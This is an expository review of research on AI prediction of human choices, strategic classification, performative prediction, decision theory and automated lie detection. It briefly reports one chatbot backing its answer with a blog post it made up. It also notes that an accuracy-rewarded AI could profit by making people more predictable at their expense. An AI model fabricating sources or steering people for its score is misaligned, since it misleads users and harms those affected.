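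Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, reads a transcript of someone's session in a psychology experiment and predicts what they will choose next. Its developers further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that Centaur outperformed every specialised model that psychologists had built for those tasks.

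In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data as Centaur and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on people it had not seen. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524 on their measure, equivalent to giving a probability of about 59% to the choice each person made. The models' scores were so close together that they may have been near the limit of what anyone could predict in those experiments. On experiments unlike the training data, the scores were far apart and larger models did clearly better.

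In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) combined a few established principles of memory and learning in a model called CORE. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

These models rely heavily on what the person has just done in the same task. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that facts about the person add very little. The researchers gave language models participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, in experiments with 208,021 participants. The average effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Ahn similarly found that a person's own earlier answer to a survey question captured 58% of what was stable and particular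 about how they answered it, while the language model, which had everything except that answer, captured about 10%. An applicant's last ten reports would probably predict her next one better than a long personality profile would.

A system can also predict behaviour well without modelling how someone decides, which functional decision theory (FDT) requires it to do. Pirolli argues that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models don't explain how people choose, but found that they do more than continue a pattern of key presses. Hiding the content of what participants saw, including the results of their choices, removed 75.7% of what the models had learned. That doesn't show that the models reason as the participants did. If the aid programme used a system like Centaur, an applicant who follows FDT couldn't tell from its accuracy alone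 how much its forecast depended on how she decides.

In the most recent large comparison, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues hid some of each person's answers and asked models to fill them in using the person's other answers or writing. Averaged over 29 kinds of data, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got between 39% and 42% of the hidden answers exactly right. A much smaller model without special training got 38%. The researchers trained that smaller model on psychological data to make Chiron, which got 50%. On four questionnaires left out of its prediction training, Chiron got 39% and the other models got 31% to 37%.

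Many of these questions have five or more options, so 50% is well above chance and, like Peng's 0.748, is not a value of p. The test is easier than Peng's in one way, because the hidden answers often come from the same questionnaire as the visible ones. Still, the result suggests special training currently helps more than general ability does. Ye and colleagues say nobody should use Chiron for automated decisions about jobs, credit or insurance, which are similar to the decision in the aid report example.

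### Posts, phones and a guess about Newcomb's problem

Questionnaires show what people say about themselves, and an AI might learn more from what they do. Social media has given modest results so far. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* compared personality scores that two models inferred from two years of Facebook activity with people's descriptions of themselves. The best correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three other older models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of posts. Reading the posts did not consistently help, and the models were often wrong about people with unusually high or low scores.

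Phones record behaviour in much more detail. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 360,000 actions, and trained a model to predict what each person would do next. Another language model scored the similarity between the predicted and actual sequences from 0 to 1. Only 17.1% of all predictions scored 0.5 or more, compared with 26% of those the model was most confident about. This is much harder than forecasting a true or false report, because someone holding a phone could do thousands of different things.

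In 2026 a blogger who could not recall ever writing publicly about Newcomb's problem asked three chatbots what he would do in it. All three correctly predicted that he would take one box. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance at 80%, though it had only circumstantial evidence, such as his involvement in the rationalist community and a link he had once posted to a discussion of functional decision theory. ChatGPT put it at 70% to 80%. Gemini supported its answer with a blog post that it had made up.

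This example shows how a forecast can far exceed Newcomb's threshold of 0.5005 without any deep knowledge of the person, though one correct guess can't show how accurate the models are. The evidence was mostly about the people he spends time with. He knows who they are, so he could have guessed the forecast himself, as could the applicant who knows her postal district.

### Comparisons with human judges

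Few studies give people and AI the same information about someone and ask both to predict what that person will do. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested how well each could predict a person's ratings of photographs. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. An AI system interviewed each person, learned from 255 of that person's ratings and predicted the other 45. Five other participants saw the same 255 ratings and a summary of the interview, then made their own predictions.

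The AI system beat the best of the five human judges for 22 of the 30 people. So did a simpler image model that used only the ratings. Among the general-purpose models, which saw just 12 sample ratings at a time, GPT-5 beat the best human judge for 16 people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 14. The human judges' guesses leaned towards their own tastes, a bias that an AI without tastes of its own might avoid.

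These judges were strangers, and friends might have done better. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* compares language models with people who know someone well. The models rated people's psychological symptoms from a few minutes of recorded diary entries, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the people's own ratings. In earlier research, the correlation for close friends, family and clinicians was 0.43 to 0.45. The models' result is impressive for so little material, but it measures agreement about symptoms rather than success in predicting choices.

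Studies of court decisions have compared algorithms with experts at predicting real conduct. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' pretrial release decisions with an algorithm's predictions of who would fail to appear in court. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it left out some of the irrelevant details that swayed them in individual cases. But another study in the review found that a risk score made more mistakes than judges about who would reoffend.

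In some narrow tasks, current AI can predict people better than strangers or experts can. The evidence doesn't yet show that it can predict a person's choices better than their spouse or an old friend could. An AI that could do so would be closer to the predictor in the reverse of Newcomb's problem.

### The retest ceiling

People are not perfectly consistent, which limits how well anyone can predict them. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues calculate that 61.2% of the variation between people was stable and 38.8% was noise that changed between occasions. An AI with no information related to the noise can explain at most 61.2% of the variation. The twins explained 5.28%, so most of what they missed was stable and could in principle be predicted.

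This ceiling is higher than the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. Suppose an applicant would tell the truth nine times out of ten in a given situation, with nothing to indicate when she will lie. Two of her reports would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but an AI that always predicted that she would tell the truth would be right 90% of the time. Her reports match each other less often because both vary randomly, while the AI's prediction stays the same.

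The same reasoning helps explain another of Abe's results. People rated the same photographs again more than two weeks later, and on average the AI system's predictions were closer to their original ratings than their new ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than their future self can. That may be true, but a system that had learned only a person's usual taste could also come closer to the original ratings than a noisy second rating does.

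The highest accuracy an AI can reach also depends on the situation and on what the AI can observe. If an applicant lies only in months when she can't pay her rent, her lies look random to an AI that has only her personality scores, but not to one that can see her bank account.

### Why weak forecasts can still matter

A correlation of 0.197 sounds too low to affect anyone's decision, but the threshold in the aid report example is only 0.55. To compare the two, suppose that honesty varies between people along a bell curve, as many survey answers roughly do. The more honest half of applicants file true reports, and the AI approves the half that it ranks as more honest. If the AI's ranking scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with honesty, its accuracy for both kinds of applicant is:

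- p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

A true report's expected payoff, given the choice, then exceeds a false one's by $20,000 × p − $11,000.

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation | Accuracy (p) | Advantage of a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.145 | 54.6% | −$70 |
| Full digital twin | 0.197 | 56.3% | $260 |
| The person's own earlier answer | 0.612 | 71.0% | $3,190 |
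| Everything stable about the person | 0.782 | 78.6% | $4,720 |

The first two correlations come from Peng's studies and the other two from the retest data, so the table gives only a rough idea of the scale. It suggests that today's digital twins would barely pass the threshold if honesty were as predictable as a typical survey answer. Under evidential decision theory, a selfish applicant who knew only the AI's overall accuracy would then have a slight reason to tell the truth.

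Even this slight reason could disappear if she knew how the AI used her demographics, as in the postal district case. In Peng's data, facts such as age, income and political party accounted for about half of what the language model explained, and the rest would probably be too weak to pass 0.55 on its own.

The more a person gains from a false report, the more accurate the AI must be to make the true report the better choice. If a false report gained $5,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would rise to 75%, well above the accuracy of current twins but below the 78.6% in the last row. At $6,000 it would be 80%, and even an AI that captured everything stable about people would not be accurate enough.

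## Scoring systems that react to the people they score

An AI could pass the 0.55 threshold in the aid report example by learning which traits honest applicants share, such as age, district or payment history, or by modelling how the individual applicant decides. Its accuracy might be the same either way, but an applicant following functional decision theory (FDT) has a reason to tell the truth only if the AI models how she decides.

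Lenders, employers and insurers already score people from their traits, and people react to the scores. Someone who learns which traits a scoring system uses can often change them before it scores her, an option Newcomb's problem leaves out. The reason a score gives people to be honest therefore depends on when they choose as well as on what the score is based on.

### Responding to a published rule

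Researchers call one version of this situation strategic classification. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people then change the features it looks at whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write a person's best response as the new features x′ that maximise:

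- γ × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

x stands for her current features, f(x′) is 1 if the rule would accept her and 0 otherwise, γ is the value of acceptance to her, and c is the cost of changing from x to x′.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a credit score of at least 620. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their scores for $20 a point without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant at 590 will spend $600 to get the loan, but one at 560 won't spend $1,200. Everyone between 570 and 620 therefore moves to exactly 620. The lender can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 670, but then a reliable borrower at 640 has to spend $600 to get a loan she already deserved. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this cost to qualified people the "social burden". They prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, expecting people to respond this precisely leads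 a lender to choose a rule that imposes the largest social burden.

Real borrowers don't seem to adjust their scores precisely to a lender's cutoff. If they did, many would have scores right at the cutoff and nobody would be just below it. Lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for their best rates in 2003, yet credit scores from that year show no jump there. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only because teachers were raising scores that fell just short, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest modelling each person as responding to a slightly wrong version of the rule, which leads the lender to choose a less demanding cutoff.

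People's mistakes also follow patterns. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds three findings from behavioural economics to the model: people feel losses more than equal gains, judge results against their own expectations, and exaggerate small chances. For example, an applicant who feels costs twice as strongly as gains won't spend more than $500 to get a loan worth $1,000. If the lender has raised its cutoff to 670, the reliable borrower at 640 gives up and the lender loses a good customer. Lv and colleagues call this "over-defence", because the lender guards against changes that people don't make. The opposite mistake, "under-defence", happens when people who fear rejection change their features more than the lender expected and get past its rule.

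### Gaming a score and improving what it measures

The applicants who paid to raise their scores were gaming the system, since they were no more likely to repay than before. Others might raise their scores by paying off debts, which would make them better borrowers. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model this difference by giving each person a true feature, such as real income, and an observed one, such as declared income. Improving raises both features but costs much more than faking, which raises only the observed one.

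They then model banks and borrowers who keep adapting to one another as successful strategies spread. When banks are bad at detecting fakes, they tend to become so strict that good borrowers face a heavy burden in meeting their requirements. Better detection reduces this burden and can lead weak borrowers to improve. Banks can also encourage improvement by telling rejected applicants what to change. Retraining the scoring algorithm more often, an apparent remedy for gaming, can in this model lead to a state in which most unqualified borrowers fake.

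*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) tests classifiers on simulated people who can both game the classifier and improve their qualifications. A classifier's score rises for each qualified person it accepts and falls for each unqualified one. Cautious designs that accounted for gaming consistently did better than designs that ignored it, and results were generally better when people took more of their chances to improve.

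In the aid report example, the true feature is whether the applicant will tell the truth. The observed features are whatever the AI treats as signs of honesty, perhaps prompt replies and a clean payment record. If these are easy to fake, publishing the rule mostly helps liars. Parfit objected to Gauthier that it would be best to look trustworthy and cheat in secret, which is in effect a plan for gaming such a score. The plan would fail against an AI that could detect any pretence, and an applicant who wanted a better forecast would have to become more honest.

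### Scores that change what they measure

A score can also change people's behaviour when nobody is trying to influence it. If a bank considers a borrower risky, it may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

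Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model. The paper introduces a map, D, from each model to the data that people produce once an institution is using it, so D(θ) is the data that follow from using model θ. In strategic classification, for example, D(θ) contains the features that people adopt in response to the rule. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, the institution might aim for either of two models:

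- A stable model, θ<sub>S</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> Risk(θ, D(θ<sub>S</sub>)). No other model has a lower error on the data that θ<sub>S</sub> produces, so retraining on those data changes nothing.
- An optimal model, θ<sub>O</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> Risk(θ, D(θ)). No other model has a lower error when we judge each one on the data it produces itself.

Perdomo and colleagues show how the two can differ using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a simple credit example. Before a bank starts scoring people, 70% of borrowers with good records and 30% of those with bad records repay. The bank then gives better terms to people with higher forecasts. Every four percentage points that a forecast is above 50% raise the borrower's real chance of repaying by one point, and every four points below 50% lower it by one point.

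| Model | Forecast (good / bad record) | Actual repayment (good / bad record) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% | 0.190 |
| Retrained once | 75% / 25% | 76.3% / 23.8% | 0.181 |
| Stable | 76.7% / 23.3% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, although the bank's terms caused part of the gap between the two groups. The optimal model exaggerates the gap but has a lower error, because its forecasts push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes repayment easier to predict. Only 20% of people with bad records now repay, compared with 30% before the bank scored anyone. An AI rewarded only for accuracy could therefore benefit from making people more predictable, even at their expense.

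In this example, each round of retraining changes the model a quarter as much as the round before, so the bank soon reaches the stable model. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

- ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data can shift when the model changes slightly, γ now measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Retraining is therefore guaranteed to converge if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, it can cycle without settling. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers may crowd onto it. If the app then forecasts a jam, they may stay away, making that forecast wrong too.

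Stability also depends on how people respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a lender may have no stable rule if some borrowers respond to its rule with perfect precision and the rest ignore it. Stable rules do exist when borrowers respond imprecisely.

The theory is much more developed than the evidence. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no study that has recorded the map D by using a series of models on real people. That would be expensive and sometimes unethical, so researchers usually invent a reaction and add it to real or artificial data. They also point out that the standard theory assumes people can respond to a model's exact settings, when most people see only its decisions. In lending, it may also take years for people to adjust and for the bank to learn who defaults.

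### When the choice comes

A person's choice can affect their own score, come after it, or help train the model that scores other people. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) agree about choices of the first kind, but they can disagree about the other two.

| When the person chooses | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the institution scores her | Change if the gain exceeds the cost | Same | Same |
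| After it has scored her from traits alone | Take the sure gain | Depends on what she knows about her traits | Take the sure gain |
| After it has modelled how she decides | Take the sure gain | Be honest if her choice is strong enough evidence about the forecast | Be honest if her way of deciding shifts the forecast enough |
| Before it trains its next model | Count only the effects of her own record | Also count what her choice suggests about similar people | Also count people who decide by the same procedure |

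A job applicant might hear that an employer's software favours a certain certificate and take the course before applying. A driver might brake more gently while her insurer is using a tracking device to set her premium. In both cases the act causes the better score. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the three theories agree whenever an act is correlated with outcomes only because it causes them. These cases therefore involve ordinary incentives and are not versions of Newcomb's problem, however accurate the score is. An applicant who becomes honest before the AI assesses her is also responding to an ordinary incentive.

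### Choosing after the score

Suppose an insurer decides each January which drivers will get a $1,000 rebate in December. It chooses the drivers it expects not to exaggerate a claim, and tells nobody its choices until December. In July a driver files a claim that she could exaggerate by $100 with no chance of being checked. The reward is ten times the gain from lying, as in the aid report example, so the accuracy threshold is again 0.55. CDT recommends exaggerating because the insurer has already made its decision.

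If the insurer forecasts honesty from postal districts alone, FDT also recommends exaggerating. The driver's decision affects neither her district nor the forecast, so being honest would cost her $100 without changing her chance of a rebate.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay by a defender of this approach, accepts this result and applies it to MacAskill's predictor, whose only evidence is that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A Scot who takes both gets the best result, because the predictor expected one box. Faking a Scottish accent would help an English person only if the predictor went by accents. That would be gaming the score beforehand, which CDT also recommends if it is worthwhile.

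MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether an insurer's model runs the same procedure as the driver. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows one. The two calculators are doing different sums if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same sum in different notation if the foreign convention reverses that meaning. He thinks that whether they are doing the same sum depends on how we interpret the symbols, so FDT's advice does too.

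The essay on pragmatic FDT replies that the exact interpretation doesn't matter, because we can match the two calculators' outputs by relabelling them. In its version of the theory, a person should look for a reliable match between her decisions and the predictor's forecasts that she can use to her advantage, and follow CDT if she can't find one. This makes the theory easier to apply when a predictor simulates someone in detail. It helps less with an insurer that has studied thousands of drivers and five years of one driver's claims, because that driver can't easily tell how much of the forecast reflects the way she decides.

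Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to quantify this. He separates a person's decision theory from her other traits, such as age, sex and education, and allows each to influence the forecast. He then asks which theory a government should teach everyone to maximize average wealth. If the forecasts depend only on age, sex and education, teaching people to take one box leaves the forecasts unchanged, and everyone loses the sure gain. If the predictor also reads body language or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding might affect, teaching people to take one box could make the forecasts more favorable.

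Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing from people taught CDT than from people taught EDT. Sjölander finds that CDT does better on average when Δ is less than x/z, where x is the sure gain and z is the prize. For the insurer, x/z is 0.1, so teaching people to be honest leaves them better off on average only if it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than ten percentage points. An applicant following FDT in the aid report example needs a shift of the same size. Sjölander's result is about what to teach people before a predictor assesses them, so a causal decision theorist can accept it and still recommend exaggerating in July.

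### What the predictor knows that the person doesn't

Under EDT, the advice to the driver depends on whether her choice would still be evidence about the forecast after she has accounted for everything else she knows, not on whether the insurer used her district or a model of how she decides. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out how much more the predictor must know than the person.

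In his version, the predictor knows everything the person knows and perhaps more. It estimates the chance that she will take one box, then fills the box with exactly that probability. Applied to the insurer, let h be the driver's own probability that she will be honest. Let v be the variance she expects in the insurer's forecast, a measure of how far it may turn out to be from h. Honesty has at least as high an expected payoff, given the choice, when:

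- r/R ≤ v / (h × (1 − h))

Here r is the gain from exaggerating and R is the rebate, so r/R is 0.1. Suppose the driver thinks she is equally likely to be honest or to exaggerate.

| Forecasts she thinks equally likely | v / (h × (1 − h)) | Chance of a rebate if honest | Chance if she exaggerates | Better choice under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | 50% | 50% | Exaggerate |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | 52% | 48% | Exaggerate |
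| 30% or 70% | 0.16 | 58% | 42% | Be honest |

If the insurer knows no more than she does, its forecast will match her estimate, and she learns nothing new about the rebate from her choice. The more she expects it to know, the further its forecast may be from her estimate, and the stronger the case for honesty becomes. If she knows everything the insurer knows, she can work out its forecast and has no reason under EDT to be honest. In reality, each would know things the other didn't. Hoang expects the same general pattern in that case but leaves the proof as an open problem.

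A superhuman AI might know far more about people than they know about themselves, even if it had only a long list of their traits. EDT could then recommend honesty because of a gene variant that the driver didn't know she had, while FDT would still recommend exaggerating. Some defenders of EDT would disagree, because the temptation she feels is already evidence of the trait, like the smoker's craving in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, also leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts it would have little evidential reason to be honest with an AI that used only traits.

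### Choices that train the next model

When a borrower defaults, she adds a record to the data that the lender will use to train its next model. Suppose one of 10,000 similar borrowers, each with a $10,000 loan, is thinking of defaulting although she could repay. Her default would raise the group's default rate by 0.01 percentage points. If the lender passes on the expected loss, each borrower in next year's group of 10,000 will pay $1 more, or $10,000 in total. If both groups were a hundred times larger, each borrower would pay one cent more, but the total would be the same.

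Suppose a borrower would gain $300 by defaulting, after any penalties, and plans to borrow again next year. If she cares only about her own money, CDT recommends defaulting, since her record will add only $1 to her own costs. If she cares about the other borrowers as much as herself, CDT recommends repaying, since the $10,000 her default would add to their costs outweighs her gain.

FDT may recommend repaying even if she is selfish. Levinstein and Soares explain that someone following FDT imagines every instance of her decision procedure changing together. If 500 of the 10,000 borrowers decide as she does, she should compare a world where all 500 repay with one where all 500 default. Their defaults would raise the rate by five percentage points and cost her $500 next year, more than the $300 she would gain. EDT also recommends repaying if her choice is good evidence of what those 500 will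 do, and it also counts people who tend to choose as she does for other reasons. Hoang describes a similar argument for voting, in which someone who decides to vote has reason to expect people like her to vote too.

If she never borrows again and cares only about herself, none of the three theories gives her a reason to repay in order to influence the next model, because only other people will bear the consequences. The aid report example also lacks this incentive, because the programme never learns who lied.

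## Machine lie detection and the incentive to tell the truth

The selfish applicant in the aid report example can lie at no risk because nobody checks her report. Suppose the AI also reads the report after she files it and looks for signs of lying. What she writes then affects what the AI finds, so causal decision theory (CDT) gives her a reason to tell the truth, even if the AI has never tried to predict her. If the AI only made a forecast beforehand, she has only the Newcomb reason to tell the truth, which CDT rejects.

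### How large the incentive is

Let t be the probability that the AI flags a false report, and f the probability that it flags a true one. A flag costs the applicant L, and a lie gains her g. Compared with filing a true report that the AI doesn't flag, her expected results are:

- True report: −f × L.
- False report: g − t × L.

Honesty pays when (t − f) × L is greater than g. If a flag costs her the $10,000 grant and a lie gains $1,000, the AI has to flag lies just over ten percentage points more often than true reports. A detector equally accurate on lies and true reports does this once its accuracy passes 55%. A forecast has the same threshold because the sums are the same, but with lie detection her own report causes the loss.

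The gap between t and f has to hold for the individual applicant. If the AI flagged every report from districts where lying is common, no applicant could change her own result by telling the truth, just as with forecasts based on postal districts. Research on lie detection may contain a similar flaw. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 studies, about a quarter of which used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by telling the two groups of writers apart.

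### Deterring liars and accusing them

A detector can deter lying even if most of the statements it flags are true. Suppose 5% of 1,000 statements are lies, t is 0.8 and f is 0.2. The detector flags 40 of the 50 lies and 190 of the 950 true statements, so only 40 of its 230 flags are right. Yet the gap between t and f is 0.6, six times what is needed to deter lying in the aid programme. If the threat of detection stopped all lying, every flag would be wrong.

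With a $10,000 penalty, each honest applicant loses $2,000 on average and would prefer that there were no detector. The programme could reduce this harm by lowering the penalty, since anything above $1,667 (g divided by the gap) is enough to deter a $1,000 lie. Honest applicants would then lose about $333 each on average. With a worse detector, even the smallest effective penalty can be expensive for them. If f is more than half of t, it takes more from them on average than the lie would have gained.

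The programme might punish only when a flag is more likely right than wrong. With the same detector, it would have to ignore flags on anyone whose chance of lying the AI had put below 20%. An applicant with a well-earned reputation for honesty could then lie without being punished. The AI's favourable forecast would have removed her causal reason to tell the truth, leaving only the Newcomb reason.

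The polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating, is an older example of this problem. The US National Research Council concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that polygraph tests about a specific incident do much better than chance but are far from perfect. It also considered a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also implicate about 1,600 loyal employees.

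### How accurate current detectors are

Unaided people detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of interview transcripts in which ordinary people were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Algorithms trained for the task reached 69% to 77%.

The 2026 review pooled 3,653 programs that look for lies in text. They averaged 74.4% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths. Older methods, in which trained people score a statement for features such as detail, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues think verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70% to 75% under current research methods. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical programs, perhaps because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them on examples.

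Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training them for the task. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, opinions about friends and interviews about cheating. They were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people. Giving them passages from the scientific literature on deception did not improve their accuracy. The theory of deception they had to apply also made little difference to accuracy, but they judged 88% of statements true under one theory and 32% under another.

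Real lies may be harder to spot than the invented stories in most experiments. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked about 1,000 people to describe something that had happened to them, then to rewrite the account with lies that would benefit them, such as exaggerating an injury to an insurer. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was still true. A language model trained on the accounts classified them as honest or deceptive with 64% accuracy.

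When half the statements are lies, the gap between t and f is twice the accuracy, minus one. The table applies this to the $1,000 lie in the aid report example. The second and fourth rows assume that the detector is equally accurate about lies and truths. The third row describes a detector that von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained on statements about weekend plans in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024).

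| Detector | Accuracy | Gap (t − f) | Penalty needed to deter | Average loss to an honest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained language models (Markowitz and Levine) | 54.6% | 0.09 | $10,900 | $4,000 |
| Model trained on partly true accounts (Loconte and Kleinberg) | 64% | 0.28 | $3,600 | $1,300 |
| Model trained on weekend plans (von Schenk and colleagues) | 66.9% | 0.34 | $3,000 | $1,400 |
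| Average of 3,653 programs (Loconte and colleagues) | 74.4% | 0.49 | $2,050 | $520 |

The untrained models fall just short of what the aid programme needs, while the trained ones pass easily. But in the second and third rows, honest people lose more than a liar stood to gain.

These accuracies may overstate how well the programs would do in real use. Only about 12% of the studies in the 2026 review could verify which statements were true, and accuracy fell by almost five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a new set of data. Where 90% of statements were of one kind, the average program was right 83.6% of the time, less than the 90% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Detectors that use video also have trouble with new settings. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) reports top accuracies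 of 63.4% and 60.4% in the two stages of a competition on this problem, and *SVC 2026* (2026), which covers the next competition, still describes it as a key challenge.

On the other hand, the review covers studies published up to March 2025, and Markowitz and Levine's four models are not among the strongest of late 2026. A superhuman AI might notice signs that today's programs miss. But if some lies leave no trace in a person's words, even a superhuman AI couldn't detect them from the words alone. It would probably gain more from comparing the words with other evidence, such as bank records, which was not available in most of these experiments. The language model in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tended to treat plausible statements as honest, so it missed plausible lies. An AI with the same tendency might also flag an honest applicant whose story was strange.

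### What people do with the verdict

A detector deters liars only if somebody acts on what it finds. Von Schenk and colleagues tested whether people do. Each of 768 participants wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. The judges earned £0.50 for a correct judgement, and an accusation put the writer's bonus at risk.

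Without the algorithm, judges accused 19% of authors. In another group, judges could buy the algorithm's verdict for £0.05. About a third did, and they accused 58% of authors. These buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with. In a further group, the researchers withheld the verdict from everyone who tried to buy it and refunded the £0.05. These judges accused 28% of authors, not significantly more than the 21% accused by judges who hadn't tried to buy it.

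The published totals also show how often judges accused liars and honest authors, which are the t and f that an author would face.

| Who decides | Lies accused (t) | True statements accused (f) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 15.7% | 22.7% | −7.1 points |
| Judges who could buy the verdict | 32.5% | 31.0% | 1.6 points |
| Judges who all saw the verdict | 36.9% | 23.9% | 12.9 points |
| The algorithm alone | 80.8% | 47.1% | 33.7 points |

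Judges alone accused honest authors more often than liars, though the difference may be due to chance. Letting judges buy the verdict increased accusations but created almost no incentive to be honest, because the extra accusations were against truth-tellers nearly as often as liars. At the aid programme's stakes, only the last two arrangements would deter a lie. The algorithm alone would deter lying best, but it would accuse almost half of the honest authors.

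Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it followed 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Loconte and colleagues found a similar reluctance in a 2025 experiment that showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious detector. Participants departed more from the detector's verdict the more confident it appeared, especially when it called a statement a lie. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, a program was 69% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it. In *Lie Against AI*, an experiment in which sellers could lie to buyers by video, the buyers seldom used a lie-detection algorithm.

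### Whether people lie more to machines

People may feel less reluctant to lie to an AI than to another person, which would effectively increase g. They seem to cheat machines more when nobody can detect the lie. Cohn and colleagues found in 2022 that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. People who intended to cheat also preferred to deal with a machine. The usual explanation is that people care less about how they appear to a machine.

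Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested what happens when the listener can catch a lie. Each of 170 students privately drew a numbered card, nearly always a 2, and reported the number. One winner per session received €15 times the reported number, subject to a check by either a person or a computer. Reporting a 6 instead of a 2 raised the prize from €30 to €90 but carried a 40% chance of ending up with €15. By the formula above, lying was well worth it, because it added €60 to the prize and the check cost a liar €30 on average.

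When students knew the rules of the check, about half were honest whether a person or a computer carried it out. When the rules were secret, 47% of those facing the computer claimed a 6, compared with 21% of those facing a person and 10% of those facing a computer with known rules. The chances of punishment were the same throughout. The groups had only about 40 students each, but the result suggests that an AI whose workings people can't understand may deter them less than its accuracy would justify. Publishing t and f might strengthen the deterrent.

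In *Experimental economics for machine learning*, people who reported a die roll to a camera lied about as much as people in the original experiment, which had no camera, although a program trained on the recordings could detect lies with 67% accuracy. Talking to a machine might make lies harder to detect. In *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars*, liars sweated more than truth-tellers if they thought a person was controlling the on-screen interviewer, but not if they thought a computer was.

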